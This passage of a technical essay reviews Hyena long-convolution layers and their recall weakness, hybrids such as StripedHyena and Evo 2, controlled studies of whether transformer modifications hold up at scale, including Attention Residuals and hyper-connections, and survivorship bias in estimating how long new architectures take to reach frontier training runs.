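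Calculating the sum directly would take n(n+1)/2 multiplications per channel for n tokens, as many as full attention has scores. The fast Fourier transform avoids this by converting the input and the filter into frequencies, where a convolution becomes one multiplication per frequency, and then converting the result back. The number of operations grows in proportion to n log n. By Poli and colleagues' formula, a million tokens take about 200 million operations per channel, compared with a trillion for the direct sum.

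A convolution alone weights tokens the same way in every text, so Hyena adds gates that depend on the content. Trained matrices and a three-token filter turn the input into a value v and several gates x₁, x₂ and so on. The layer then alternates between convolution and multiplication:

z₁ = v

zₙ₊₁(t) = xₙ(t)·(hₙ ∗ zₙ)(t)

The last z is the output. The models trained on the Pile used two such steps. The table shows one step for one channel and four tokens, with the filter (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125).

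| Token | Value v | After convolution | Gate x₁ | Result z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 2 | 7.5 |

For the fourth token, the convolution gives 3 + 0.5·1 + 0.25·0 + 0.125·2 = 3.75, and the gate doubles it to 7.5. The third token's gate is 0, so its output is 0. A second step would apply another filter and another set of gates to the last column.

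### Results up to 355 million parameters

Poli and colleagues compared Hyena with GPT-style transformers on the Pile and on WikiText-103. The table gives perplexities.

| Test | Parameters | Training tokens | Transformer | Hyena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 125 million | – | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| The Pile | 125 million (Hyena: 153 million) | 10 billion | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| The Pile | 355 million | 10 billion | 9.8 | 9.8 |
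| The Pile | 355 million | 15 billion | 9.1 | 9.2 |

On WikiText-103, Hyena had a much lower perplexity than the attention approximations of 2020, such as Reformer (25.6) and Performer (26.8). Hyena was clearly promising at small scale, but there was little evidence about larger models. Poli and colleagues trained one Hyena model with 1.3 billion parameters, on only five billion tokens, and gave no transformer result to compare it with.

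*Hyena Hierarchy* reported that its 355-million-parameter model took 20% less compute to train than a transformer. The reduction was closer to 18%, from 4.77×10¹⁹ FLOP for the transformer to 3.93×10¹⁹ for Hyena. All of this saving comes from removing the quadratic part of attention, which takes up a smaller share of compute in wider models. These models were 1,024 wide and processed texts of about 2,000 tokens. At GPT-3's width, the same change would save almost nothing on texts of that length.

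Hyena used fewer operations than attention, but the Fourier transform uses GPUs inefficiently, so Hyena layers ran faster only on longer sequences. They became faster than standard attention at about 2,000 tokens, and faster than FlashAttention somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000. At 8,192 tokens they were twice as fast as FlashAttention, and at 64,000 they were 100 times as fast. Hyena's advantage was therefore in long texts, and Poli and colleagues advised combining it with attention for the best results on sequences of up to about 8,000 tokens.

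### The recall gap

Ten months later, *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), which Poli co-wrote, found that Hyena was worse than attention at every size tested. The result probably changed partly because the baseline was better. The transformer in *Zoology* used newer components from Meta's Llama models, and with 360 million parameters and 10 billion training tokens it reached a perplexity of 9.44 on the Pile, compared with 9.8 for the similar transformer in the original Hyena paper. Hyena reached 10.07 even with the same improvements.

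Arora and colleagues traced much of the gap to associative recall, the ability to repeat a connection from earlier in the text. For example, after "Hakuna Matata means no worries", a model that reads "Hakuna Matata means no" again should predict "worries". They counted a token as recall if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text. They excluded pairs that appeared more than 1,250 times in the training data, because a model could memorise those. Only 6.4% of tokens met this definition.

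| Parameters | Attention, all tokens | Hyena, all tokens | Attention, recall | Hyena, recall | Share of gap due to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 70 million | 12.99 | 15.13 | 2.41 | 9.00 | 61% |
| 125 million (Hyena: 158 million) | 11.01 | 11.60 | 2.16 | 5.00 | 100% |
| About 360 million | 9.44 | 10.07 | 1.98 | 3.83 | 98% |
| 1.4 billion | 8.19 | 9.65 | 1.91 | 3.43 | 40% |

The 1.4-billion-parameter models were trained on 50 billion tokens and the others on 10 billion. Even the largest Hyena model was worse at recall than an attention model a twentieth of its size.

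The paper's main figure, 82% of the gap explained by recall, is an average for Hyena, its forerunner H3 and the recurrent design RWKV at the three smaller sizes. It leaves out the largest Hyena model, where recall explained only 40% of the gap because Hyena also did much worse on the other tokens, with a perplexity of 11.01 against 9.86. Arora and colleagues trained just one Hyena model of that size, so poorly chosen settings may explain the result. But it is still a reason to doubt that recall was the only obstacle to scaling Hyena.

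### Why a fixed filter struggles with recall

In the "Hakuna Matata" example, suppose "worries" is five tokens before the model has to recall it. A filter with a large value at distance five would copy it forward. If another sentence came in between, the distance might be 30, and the same filter would copy the wrong token. The filter's values stay the same after training, so they cannot adjust to each text. The gates depend on the content, but they can only strengthen or weaken what the convolution has mixed. Attention calculates its weights by comparing tokens, so it can find a match at any distance.

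A Hyena model can use different channels for different distances, but it then needs more channels for longer texts. Arora and colleagues tested this with two-layer networks. Each network read a sequence such as "A 4 B 3 C 6", followed by several of the letters, and had to give the number paired with each one. Attention solved the task with a width of 64 at every length up to 512 tokens. The convolutional designs stayed below 90% accuracy unless the network was at least as wide as the sequence was long.

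Poli and colleagues had reported that Hyena reached 97.2% accuracy on an easier version of this test, with sequences of 131,000 tokens. Each sequence contained only one question, always at the end, and the vocabulary had 30 symbols. Real text may require a model to recall many items across different distances, with tens of thousands of possible tokens.

Arora and colleagues also showed that a small amount of attention was enough to close the gap. They added it to three layers of BaseConv, a simplified relative of Hyena, and in some versions applied it only at selected tokens. All the models in the table have about 360 million parameters.

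| Model | Perplexity, all tokens | Perplexity, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in every layer | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| BaseConv alone | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| With attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 |
| With attention at tokens seen earlier in the text | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| With attention at tokens chosen by the model | 9.59 | 2.61 |
| With full attention in three layers | 8.59 | 1.95 |

With three full-attention layers, the model outperformed the transformer while using 18% less compute. Random selection failed, which shows that the improvement depended on applying attention where the text required recall. This result favoured hybrids over pure convolutional models and is consistent with Kimi K3, which later used full attention in a quarter of its layers.

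### StripedHyena

Together, an American AI company, released the first large hybrid, StripedHyena, at almost the same time. The model has 7 billion parameters and alternates between attention and Hyena layers. OpenRouter's *StripedHyena Nous 7B* dates the chat version to 9 December 2023 and gives its context window as 32,768 tokens.

StripedHyena also addressed a problem with generating text, where a convolution with an arbitrary long filter needs all the earlier inputs again for each new token. If the filter shrinks by a constant factor at each step, one running number can replace those inputs. The filter in the example above halves at each step, so a program can halve the previous result and add the new input, which again gives 2, 1, 1.5 and 3.75. A sum of several such filters can describe more complicated patterns and needs only one running number for each filter. The layer can therefore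 work as a convolution during training and as a recurrent network during generation.

According to the release announcement, *Architectures for longer sequences and efficient inference*, StripedHyena outperformed Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a standard set of benchmarks and Mistral 7B on summarising long texts. But its developers built it by combining parts of Mistral, an already trained transformer, with Hyena layers and training the result further. Some of its ability may therefore have come from Mistral, so these results are weak evidence of how a hybrid trained from scratch would perform.

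### From text to DNA

DNA suits Hyena better than ordinary text does. Genome models usually treat each DNA letter as a token, so even a single gene can be thousands of tokens long, and one part of a genome can affect another very far away. DNA also has only four common letters, so a model has no large vocabulary of rare names to recall. The review *Transformer models in genomics* describes an early example, HyenaDNA, which was trained on the human genome and could process up to a million letters at once, about 500 times as many as full-attention models could at the time.

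The next step was Evo, a StripedHyena model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. Evo has 7 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion letters of microbial DNA, according to Arc Institute's *Evo*. Evo 2 followed in 2025. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the larger version has 40.3 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. Training took several months on more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*.

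Brixi and colleagues compared its training compute with that of other models:

| Model | Data | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo | DNA | 7 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.3×10²² |
| ESM 3 | Proteins | 98 billion | 0.8 trillion | 1.1×10²⁴ |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.3×10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Text | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10²⁴ |
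| Llama 3.1 | Text | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6×10²⁵ |

Evo 2 was trained with about seven times as much compute as GPT-3 and two thirds as much as DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight language model of late 2024. But Llama 3.1 used 16 times as much compute as Evo 2, and Grok-3, released in February 2025, used at least 44 times as much.

### What changed in Evo 2

Evo 2 uses a new version of the design, StripedHyena 2, which combines attention layers with three kinds of Hyena layer. One kind has filters about 7 tokens long, another has filters of 128 tokens, and only the third has filters as long as the sequence. Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, compared combinations of layers in models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion letters of DNA. Every version with Hyena layers also had five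 attention layers.

| Repeating pattern of layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 3.09 |
| Long, long, long | 2.87 |
| Short, short, long | 2.88 |
| Short, medium, long | 2.83 |

Random guessing among four letters gives a perplexity of 4, so these differences are larger than they may appear. Hyena's main novelty, its long filters, mattered less than expected. Replacing two thirds of them with 7-token filters barely changed perplexity and sped up training.

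Ku and colleagues also solved much of the hardware problem. In their design, groups of channels share a filter, so a program can compute the shorter convolutions as matrix multiplications. At 7 to 40 billion parameters, StripedHyena 2 trained 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as an optimised transformer, with the largest speedup on long sequences.

The faster short filters were important because Evo 2 processed 6.6 trillion of its 9.3 trillion training tokens in sequences of only 1,024 tokens, a length at which the original Hyena would have been slower than attention. Brixi and colleagues then lengthened the sequences in stages to a million tokens. The finished model could find a 100-letter passage hidden anywhere in a million letters of random DNA.

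### Does Evo 2 count as success at scale?

Evo 2 succeeded at scale within biology, showing that a hybrid with Hyena layers can remain stable and useful through a training run of trillions of tokens. Its training run was the largest among the biological models that Brixi and colleagues list, with about twice the compute of ESM 3. Researchers outside the project have used the model too, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports more than 100,000 downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

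It was not a frontier run, however, and at 40 billion parameters it was not very large. Poli helped develop both Hyena and the model, so the choice of Hyena was not independent. Most importantly, DNA hardly tests the weakness that Arora and colleagues found in language, because finding one exact passage in random letters is much easier than keeping track of hundreds of names, numbers and definitions in a long document.

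Part of Hyena's advantage over transformers on DNA may come from easier training, and a better training method for transformers could reduce it. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) describes training billion-parameter models on DNA, some with attention only and others based on Evo 2's design. The attention-only models repeatedly became unstable after about 10,000 steps, and their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, had to be cut to a tenth.

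Ku and colleagues explain why hybrids had not replaced transformers in language. Linear attention and similar layers are usually slower than full attention on the shorter texts common in pretraining. They save time on very long texts, but that is also where their quality falls furthest behind. StripedHyena 2 removed the slowdown on shorter texts in its developers' tests, but they published no comparable result for a large language model trained on text.

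### Short convolutions in language models

Liquid AI, where Poli and Massaroli both worked by 2025, reduced the role of long filters further. Its LFM2 language models use short convolutions in most layers and attention in the rest. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has 16 layers, six of which use attention, and its convolutions cover only three tokens. As in Hyena, gates that depend on the input multiply the values before and after the convolution.

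Liquid AI chose this layout through an automated search that measured quality, speed and memory use on real hardware. In the search, adding long convolutions or linear attention brought no further benefit once a few attention layers handled distant information. The search favoured small models that respond quickly, so the result may not hold for a very large model processing a million tokens. But it is consistent with Ku and colleagues' finding that short filters can replace most of the long ones.

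The short filters have also spread beyond convolutional models. Ku and colleagues point out that several later designs apply them to queries, keys and values, as Hyena did in 2023. The filters are a small part of Hyena's design, and another group proposed using them this way in linear attention the same year.

As of December 2026, no frontier or other very large training run is documented to have used Hyena's long convolutions. The largest documented model that uses them is Evo 2. StripedHyena, the best-known language model that uses them, had 7 billion parameters.

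## 2021 to 2026: Controlled tests of whether small-scale gains hold

Most of the promising results for designs such as Hyena and Performer come from their inventors, who choose their own baseline, data and settings. These choices can determine the result. Hyena matched the transformer in its developers' tests, but ten months later it lost to a transformer with newer components. In a controlled test, one group trains many designs with the same data, software and settings, and compares them with the same baseline.

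### Forty changes at 223 million parameters

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google (2021) reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the transformer. Their baseline was an encoder-decoder model with 223 million parameters. All but a few variants roughly matched the baseline in parameter count or computation.

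The researchers trained every model on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it for language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also separately trained each design to translate English into German. To measure the noise, they repeated the first eighth of each training run five times. The baseline's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) varied by about 0.005 between these runs.

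Most changes did not help. Of the 51 variants listed in the results, 15 finished with a lower loss than the baseline, five of them by no more than 0.011. The table shows some of the best and worst variants.

| Variant | Parameters | Final loss | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 million | 1.838 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU | 223 million | 1.789 | 3.53 |
| RMS normalisation | 223 million | 1.821 | 3.68 |
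| Switch Transformer | 1,100 million | 1.758 | 3.18 |
| Product-key memory | 421 million | 1.798 | 0.25 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 million | 1.821 | 2.24 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 million | 1.863 | 3.09 |
| Dynamic convolution | 257 million | 2.047 | 2.65 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 million | 2.053 | 0.88 |

Some of the successful changes were small, such as SwiGLU, which adds a gate to the feed-forward network, and RMS normalisation, a simpler way to keep a layer's vectors at a steady size. Others had more parameters than the baseline or ran more slowly. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had five times as many parameters, and the mixture of softmaxes was over a third slower. Product-key memory was slow mainly because the software handled it inefficiently.

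The remaining modifications that helped had been developed in Mesh TensorFlow, the codebase that Narang and colleagues used. They include mixtures of experts and some versions of the Synthesizer, which adds learned patterns to the attention scores. This suggests that some gains depend on details of the software, but that can't fully explain the success of mixtures of experts, which have since worked in many other codebases.

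Mistakes in the reimplemented code seem unlikely to explain the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check it, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

### An attempt to rescue the Universal Transformer

Narang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed for almost all variants, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage. They tested whether it had with the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer to each token repeatedly until a trained rule tells it to stop, instead of using a series of different layers like an ordinary transformer. Because the repetitions share one set of weights, the model has few parameters relative to the computation it uses. The version tested had 84 million parameters but needed 3.6 times as many operations as the baseline.

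With the standard settings, its loss after an eighth of the training was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. The researchers then tried 25 other configurations, varying the number of repetitions, the model's internal functions, its width and the learning-rate schedule. Only two improved on the standard settings, and the better one reached 2.265.

Tuning closed about 60% of the Universal Transformer's gap, using changes that the main comparison ruled out. But the successful configurations made the model slightly larger and cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, so the improvement came mostly from reducing the model's distinguishing feature.

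### Rankings that change with size

A test at one size cannot show whether a design keeps its advantage in larger models. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models with ten kinds of architecture, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Only mixtures of experts reached 40 billion, while the plain transformer and most of the others stopped at about three billion. All the models trained for the same number of steps on the same web text.

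The table gives the logarithm of perplexity for four designs. The GLU-Transformer has a gated feed-forward network similar to SwiGLU. The Evolved Transformer's layout came from an automated search. Performer replaces softmax attention with an operation that needs less compute.

| Size | Parameters of plain transformer | Plain | GLU | Evolved | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 million | 2.47 | 2.35 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
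| Small | 60 million | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.04 | 2.44 |
| Base | 223 million | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 2.23 |
| Large | 738 million | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 2.16 |
| XL | 2.9 billion | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.55 | – |

The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead of the plain Transformer at the tiny size and behind it at every larger size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it was still ahead at the small size (66.2 against 65.3) but clearly behind at the base size (70.5 against 74.0).

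Performer improved much less with size than the plain transformer. From base to large, its log-perplexity fell by 2.7% (perplexity from about 9.3 to 8.7), while the transformer's fell by 8.4% (perplexity from about 5.8 to 5.0). But Performer was already far behind at the tiny size, so no large model was needed to rule it out for this use. Performer also had little opportunity to save computation in this test, since at the base size it used only 5% fewer operations than the transformer.

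The Universal Transformer did better here than in the earlier study because Tay and colleagues made its feed-forward network much wider. Repeating its layer more often added computation without improving the results. With 283 million parameters, the wider model reached a log-perplexity of 1.67, better than the 1.75 of the 223-million-parameter transformer, but it needed 2.4 times as many operations.

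Perplexity also failed to predict how some designs would perform after fine-tuning. MLP-Mixer combines tokens in the encoder with trained weights instead of attention. From the base size to XL, its log-perplexity improved from 1.90 to 1.61, but its score on GLUE, another set of language tasks, fell from 64.4 to 57.3.

### How fitted lines cross

Tay and colleagues summarised each design's growth by fitting a straight line to its results. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of F, the number of operations for one pass through the network. Fitting lines to the values in their table, with F in trillions, gives approximately

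plain transformer: loss = 2.416 − 0.543·log₁₀F

GLU-Transformer: loss = 2.320 − 0.498·log₁₀F

The GLU line starts lower, but the plain transformer's line falls faster. According to these lines, the plain transformer would need 50% more computation to match the GLU version at F = 1, 24% more at F = 10 and only about 2% more at F = 100. The lines cross near F = 130, about twice the size of the largest models in the comparison, and beyond that point the gate would make the model worse.

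That prediction isn't reliable because the crossing lies outside the range of the data, and the measured losses flatten out instead of following a straight line. Developers adopted gated feed-forward networks anyway, and these are now standard in language models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

A single bad model can also distort a slope. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had a slope of 0.23, slightly below Performer's 0.25, because its largest version did worse than a smaller one. Tay and colleagues attributed this to how they had enlarged that version and advised readers not to trust the result. Mixtures of experts later became the basis of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

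They advised developers to be careful about committing an expensive training run to a design that drastically changes attention. This was sensible given their evidence, although K3 later used linear attention in three quarters of its layers.

### Newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters

The models in both Google studies were encoder-decoders, whereas current language models use only a decoder. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2021 experiment at Tencent with a more current baseline, a 1.2-billion-parameter model that included SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, both of which had done well in 2021. The paper's count of 20 modifications includes the unchanged baseline, so there were 19.

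Every model trained on the same 23 billion tokens in the same order, with the same learning rate and no individual tuning. The main measure was average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. Three training runs of the baseline averaged 48.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.208 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues expressed each change as a multiple of this noise:

z = (accuracy − 48.29)/0.208

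If none of the changes had any effect and each of the 19 tests had a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. To pass, a change then needed a z-score of about 3, or a gain of 0.63 points.

Twelve changes moved accuracy by more than twice the noise, six up and six down, and seven made no clear difference. Only two of the gains passed the stricter test. The researchers then trained the baseline and 12 of the modified models at three billion parameters. The table gives the difference from the baseline in percentage points.

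| Change | 1.2 billion | z | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.93 | +4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | +3.2 | failed to train |
| QK-Norm | +0.53 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | +0.34 | +1.6 | +1.69 |
| Hyper-connections | −2.03 | −9.8 | failed to train |
| Attention Residuals | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | −6.21 | −29.9 | failed to train |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

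Only Softpick and HybridNorm passed. Softpick subtracts the average attention weight from every weight and sets negative results to zero. HybridNorm normalises the vectors before attention but after the feed-forward network. At three billion parameters, HybridNorm broke down in all three training runs, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. These failures are unlikely to be bad luck, because models that normalise after a layer are known to become unstable as they get deeper.

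Sigmoid attention, which scores each token independently instead of making the weights add up to one, shows the danger of relying on loss. Its loss was only 2.4% above the baseline, but its average accuracy fell by 16 points. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 42% to almost zero. The exact averages may be unreliable, because the drops Zhao and colleagues describe for individual tests are too small to average 16 points.

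The count of two successes may be too high. The formula for z treats the noise as known, but it was estimated from only three runs. HybridNorm's result at 1.2 billion parameters came from a single run. After allowing for uncertainty in the noise estimate, a gain that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time, before any correction for multiple tests. Softpick has better evidence, with three runs and a probability of 0.5%, but multiplying by 19 to correct for multiple tests raises that to about 10%.

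The results at three billion parameters look more encouraging, since all seven promising changes that completed training stayed ahead of the baseline. But there was only one baseline run at this size, and if it did unusually badly, all seven would look better than they were. Their order also changed completely. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and QK-Norm with GeGLU, which had no significant effect at 1.2 billion, came first.

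### Attention Residuals

Two designs that alter the transformer's residual connections performed badly in this test but are now part of very large models. Kimi K3, released two months after the Tencent study, uses Attention Residuals. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a constrained form of hyper-connections.

With ordinary residual connections, each layer adds its output to a running sum. All earlier outputs count equally, and the sum grows with depth, so later layers must produce larger outputs to have any influence. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), from Moonshot AI, replaces the sum with a weighted average:

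h(l) = Σᵢ α(i, l)·v(i)

α(i, l) = exp(w(l)·norm(v(i))) / Σⱼ exp(w(l)·norm(v(j)))

Here h(l) is the input to layer l, v(i) is the output of an earlier layer i, and v(0) is the vector for the token itself. Each layer has one trained query vector, w(l), and norm rescales the outputs to a similar size. The formula is softmax attention over layers instead of tokens.

Large training runs spread the layers over many machines, and sending every earlier layer's output between them would take too long. The Kimi Team therefore groups the layers into about eight blocks and adds up the outputs within each block. This version increased training time by less than 4%.

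The Kimi Team compared models of five sizes, using settings chosen to suit the baseline. The table shows the loss for the smallest and largest models.

| Active parameters | Baseline | Attention Residuals in blocks | Constrained hyper-connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 million | 1.931 | 1.909 | 1.906 |
| 528 million | 1.719 | 1.693 | 1.694 |

The team then trained two models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, each with 48 billion parameters, three billion of them active. The model with Attention Residuals did as well as the other or better on all 15 tests. It scored 44.4% against 36.9% on difficult science questions and 57.1% against 53.5% in mathematics.

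Zhao and colleagues suggest that Attention Residuals may help only in large mixtures of experts. Size alone cannot be the reason, because the Kimi Team found a gain in a model with 194 million active parameters. The type of model could still matter, since all of the Kimi Team's models were mixtures of experts with linear attention in most layers, whereas the Tencent baseline was an ordinary transformer. But the discrepancy is very large, with Attention Residuals lowering the loss by 1% to 2% in the Kimi Team's tests and raising it by 13% at Tencent.

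The two versions also differed in initialisation and scaling. *Attention Residuals* states that every query vector must start at zero, so that all earlier layers initially have equal weight. The Tencent version started with random vectors and divided the scores by about 45, the square root of the model's width, which the original formula does not do. The division keeps the starting weights almost equal despite the random vectors, so the initialisation is probably not the problem. But the division also makes each query's effect about 45 times weaker, which could slow the learning of useful weights. Nobody has published a test of this explanation, and Zhao and colleagues maintain that their code matches the original.

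At least one other developer has found the design useful. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses Attention Residuals with four transformer layers in each block.

### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections, published in 2024, replace the single running sum with several parallel ones, called streams. If the rows of X are the streams and f is a layer, the update is

X ← A·X + bᵀ·f(c·X)

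The network learns a row of weights c that combines the streams into one input for the layer, weights b that distribute the layer's output among the streams, and a matrix A that mixes the streams with each other.

DeepSeek's *mHC* paper (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that this design became unstable in a 27-billion-parameter model. The loss suddenly rose at around step 12,000, and repeated mixing could amplify a signal by a factor of up to 3,000. Modest amplification in each layer is enough to produce a factor that large. If the rows of the mixing matrix A are (1.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.1), each layer multiplies the total of two streams by 1.3, so after 30 layers the total is about 2,600 times as large.

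The solution was to require every entry of A to be nonnegative and every row and column to add up to 1. With the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), streams of 4 and 2 become 3.5 and 2.5, and the total stays at 6 however many layers follow. The program enforces the rule by alternately rescaling the rows and columns, 20 times in all. The result is only approximate, so the largest amplification in the 27-billion-parameter model was about 1.6 instead of exactly 1. Training took 6.7% longer than with ordinary residual connections.

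| Test, 27 billion parameters | Baseline | Original hyper-connections | Constrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |

The unconstrained version also outperformed the baseline, despite its instability. The Tencent result was different, but Zhao and colleagues had tested a much simpler design. Their software could not mix the streams before each layer, so they used two streams, one of which kept a moving average of the layers' outputs. When Xie and colleagues added the components of hyper-connections one at a time, mixing the streams accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss, so the Tencent test left out the component that provided about four fifths of the benefit.

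Zhao and colleagues also say that DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, used hyper-connections, but DeepSeek's own researchers cite V3 as an example of a model with ordinary residual connections. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the constrained version came into use later, in the V4 series. Chen and colleagues describe four streams in both V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the latter of which controls its streams with gates.

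*Attention Residuals* also provides independent support for the constrained design, because its comparison comes from a competitor of DeepSeek. K3 and V4.1-Flash show that these designs can work in very large models, but neither has a published, otherwise identical version with ordinary residual connections, so the size of the benefit at that scale remains unknown.

### False negatives

A good design can fail a controlled test for several reasons. The shared settings usually suit the baseline, because researchers have spent years tuning transformers like it. LayerScale, another change that did badly at Tencent, gives each layer almost no influence at the start of training, and its inventors had tuned the other training settings to match. SSMax is meant to help with long contexts, but the Tencent models processed only 1,024 tokens at a time.

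Tuning each design separately would create a different problem. Researchers could try more settings for the design they prefer, and its advantage might come from the extra tuning. A fairer comparison would give every design, including the baseline, the same number of attempts, but this takes much more compute. Trying just 25 configurations for each of 20 models would require 500 training runs.

Noise also hides real improvements. QK-Norm, which rescales queries and keys before comparing them, gained 0.53 points at 1.2 billion parameters, below the corrected threshold of 0.63. At three billion parameters, it gained 1.39 points, the second-largest improvement. A gain too small to pass a strict test can still be useful, especially if a developer can combine it with others.

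Success under fixed settings is stronger evidence than failure, because a change that fails may only need different settings or a more faithful implementation. A change that succeeds has helped despite the disadvantage of not being tuned. Even so, the gain can disappear at the next model size, as it did with HybridNorm.

### What small tests can predict

The 2021 study's conclusion was mostly negative, but it identified several useful changes. Gated feed-forward networks, RMS normalisation and mixtures of experts all improved its 223-million-parameter model, and all three are now common in models thousands of times larger. Many of the changes that did poorly in the study, including dynamic convolutions and the Universal Transformer, have not become standard.

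Small tests are more informative when they cover several sizes. In the Kimi Team's experiments, the fitted curves for the baseline and for Attention Residuals in blocks were nearly parallel:

baseline: loss = 1.891·C^(−0.057)

Attention Residuals: loss = 1.870·C^(−0.058)

where C is training compute. At the largest size in these tests, the baseline would need 1.25 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Parallel curves suggest that this advantage should last, and the gain did persist in the 48-billion-parameter model. Xie and colleagues likewise tested constrained hyper-connections at 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters and found that the advantage shrank only slightly.

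Small synthetic tasks that test specific abilities can also help. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli et al., 2024) describes a set of these tasks, including recalling and compressing short sequences. The researchers also trained more than 500 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Designs that scored better on the synthetic tasks tended to have lower perplexity when trained with the best balance of model size and data. Researchers can therefore use the tasks to discard weak designs before training a full language model, but only for weaknesses in abilities that the tasks cover. MiniMax's mixed design looked fine in small experiments because they did not reveal the weakness in multi-hop reasoning that appeared later.

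Some improvements become more valuable with scale, the opposite of the GLU example. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the improvement they could explain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whose advantage increased with compute, so a comparison at one small size would have greatly underestimated that advantage at larger scales.

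## How counting only the successes distorts the estimate

Residual connections, the transformer and GPT-3's sparse attention layers all went from a first paper to a frontier run in less than three years. An average of such cases can underestimate how long the next good architecture will take. It leaves out the designs that failed, an error statisticians call survivorship bias, and those that will succeed but have not yet had time to do so.

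### Share, lag and chance

A forecast has to keep three quantities apart:

- π is the share of promising designs that ever reach a frontier run.
- G(t) is the share of those successful designs whose lag is t years or less.
- F(t) is the chance that a promising design reaches a frontier run within t years of publication.

The chance is the product of the other two:

F(t) = π·G(t)

Suppose researchers publish 20 promising designs. Five reach a frontier run, after 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 years, and the other 15 never do. Then π, the share of designs that ever reach a frontier run, is 5/20, or 25%. G(5), the share of successes that took five years or less, is 3/5, or 60%. The chance that a design from this group reaches a frontier run within five years is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%.

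Someone who studies only the five successes will correctly find that 60% of them took five years or less. But that figure is not a valid forecast for a new design, because nobody knows yet whether the design will succeed. In this example, the forecast would be four times too high.

More details about the successes do not help. If the same five had come from 500 designs instead of 20, their dates would be identical, but F(5) would be 0.6%. The dates therefore contain no information about π, so estimating it requires a count of the failures as well.

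### Designs that have not had time to succeed

The lags of known successes also give a biased estimate of G(t). Suppose researchers publish one promising design a year from 2015 to 2024, and every design eventually reaches a frontier run. Each is equally likely to take three or nine years, so the true average lag is six years. The table shows how many successes an observer would expect to see by the end of 2026.

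| Lag | Designs old enough to show it | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9 (2015 to 2023) | 4.5 |
| 9 years | 3 (2015 to 2017) | 1.5 |

The average lag among these successes is (4.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 9)/6, or 4.5 years. Each date is correct, but the sample includes almost all the fast designs and none of the slow ones from 2018 onwards.

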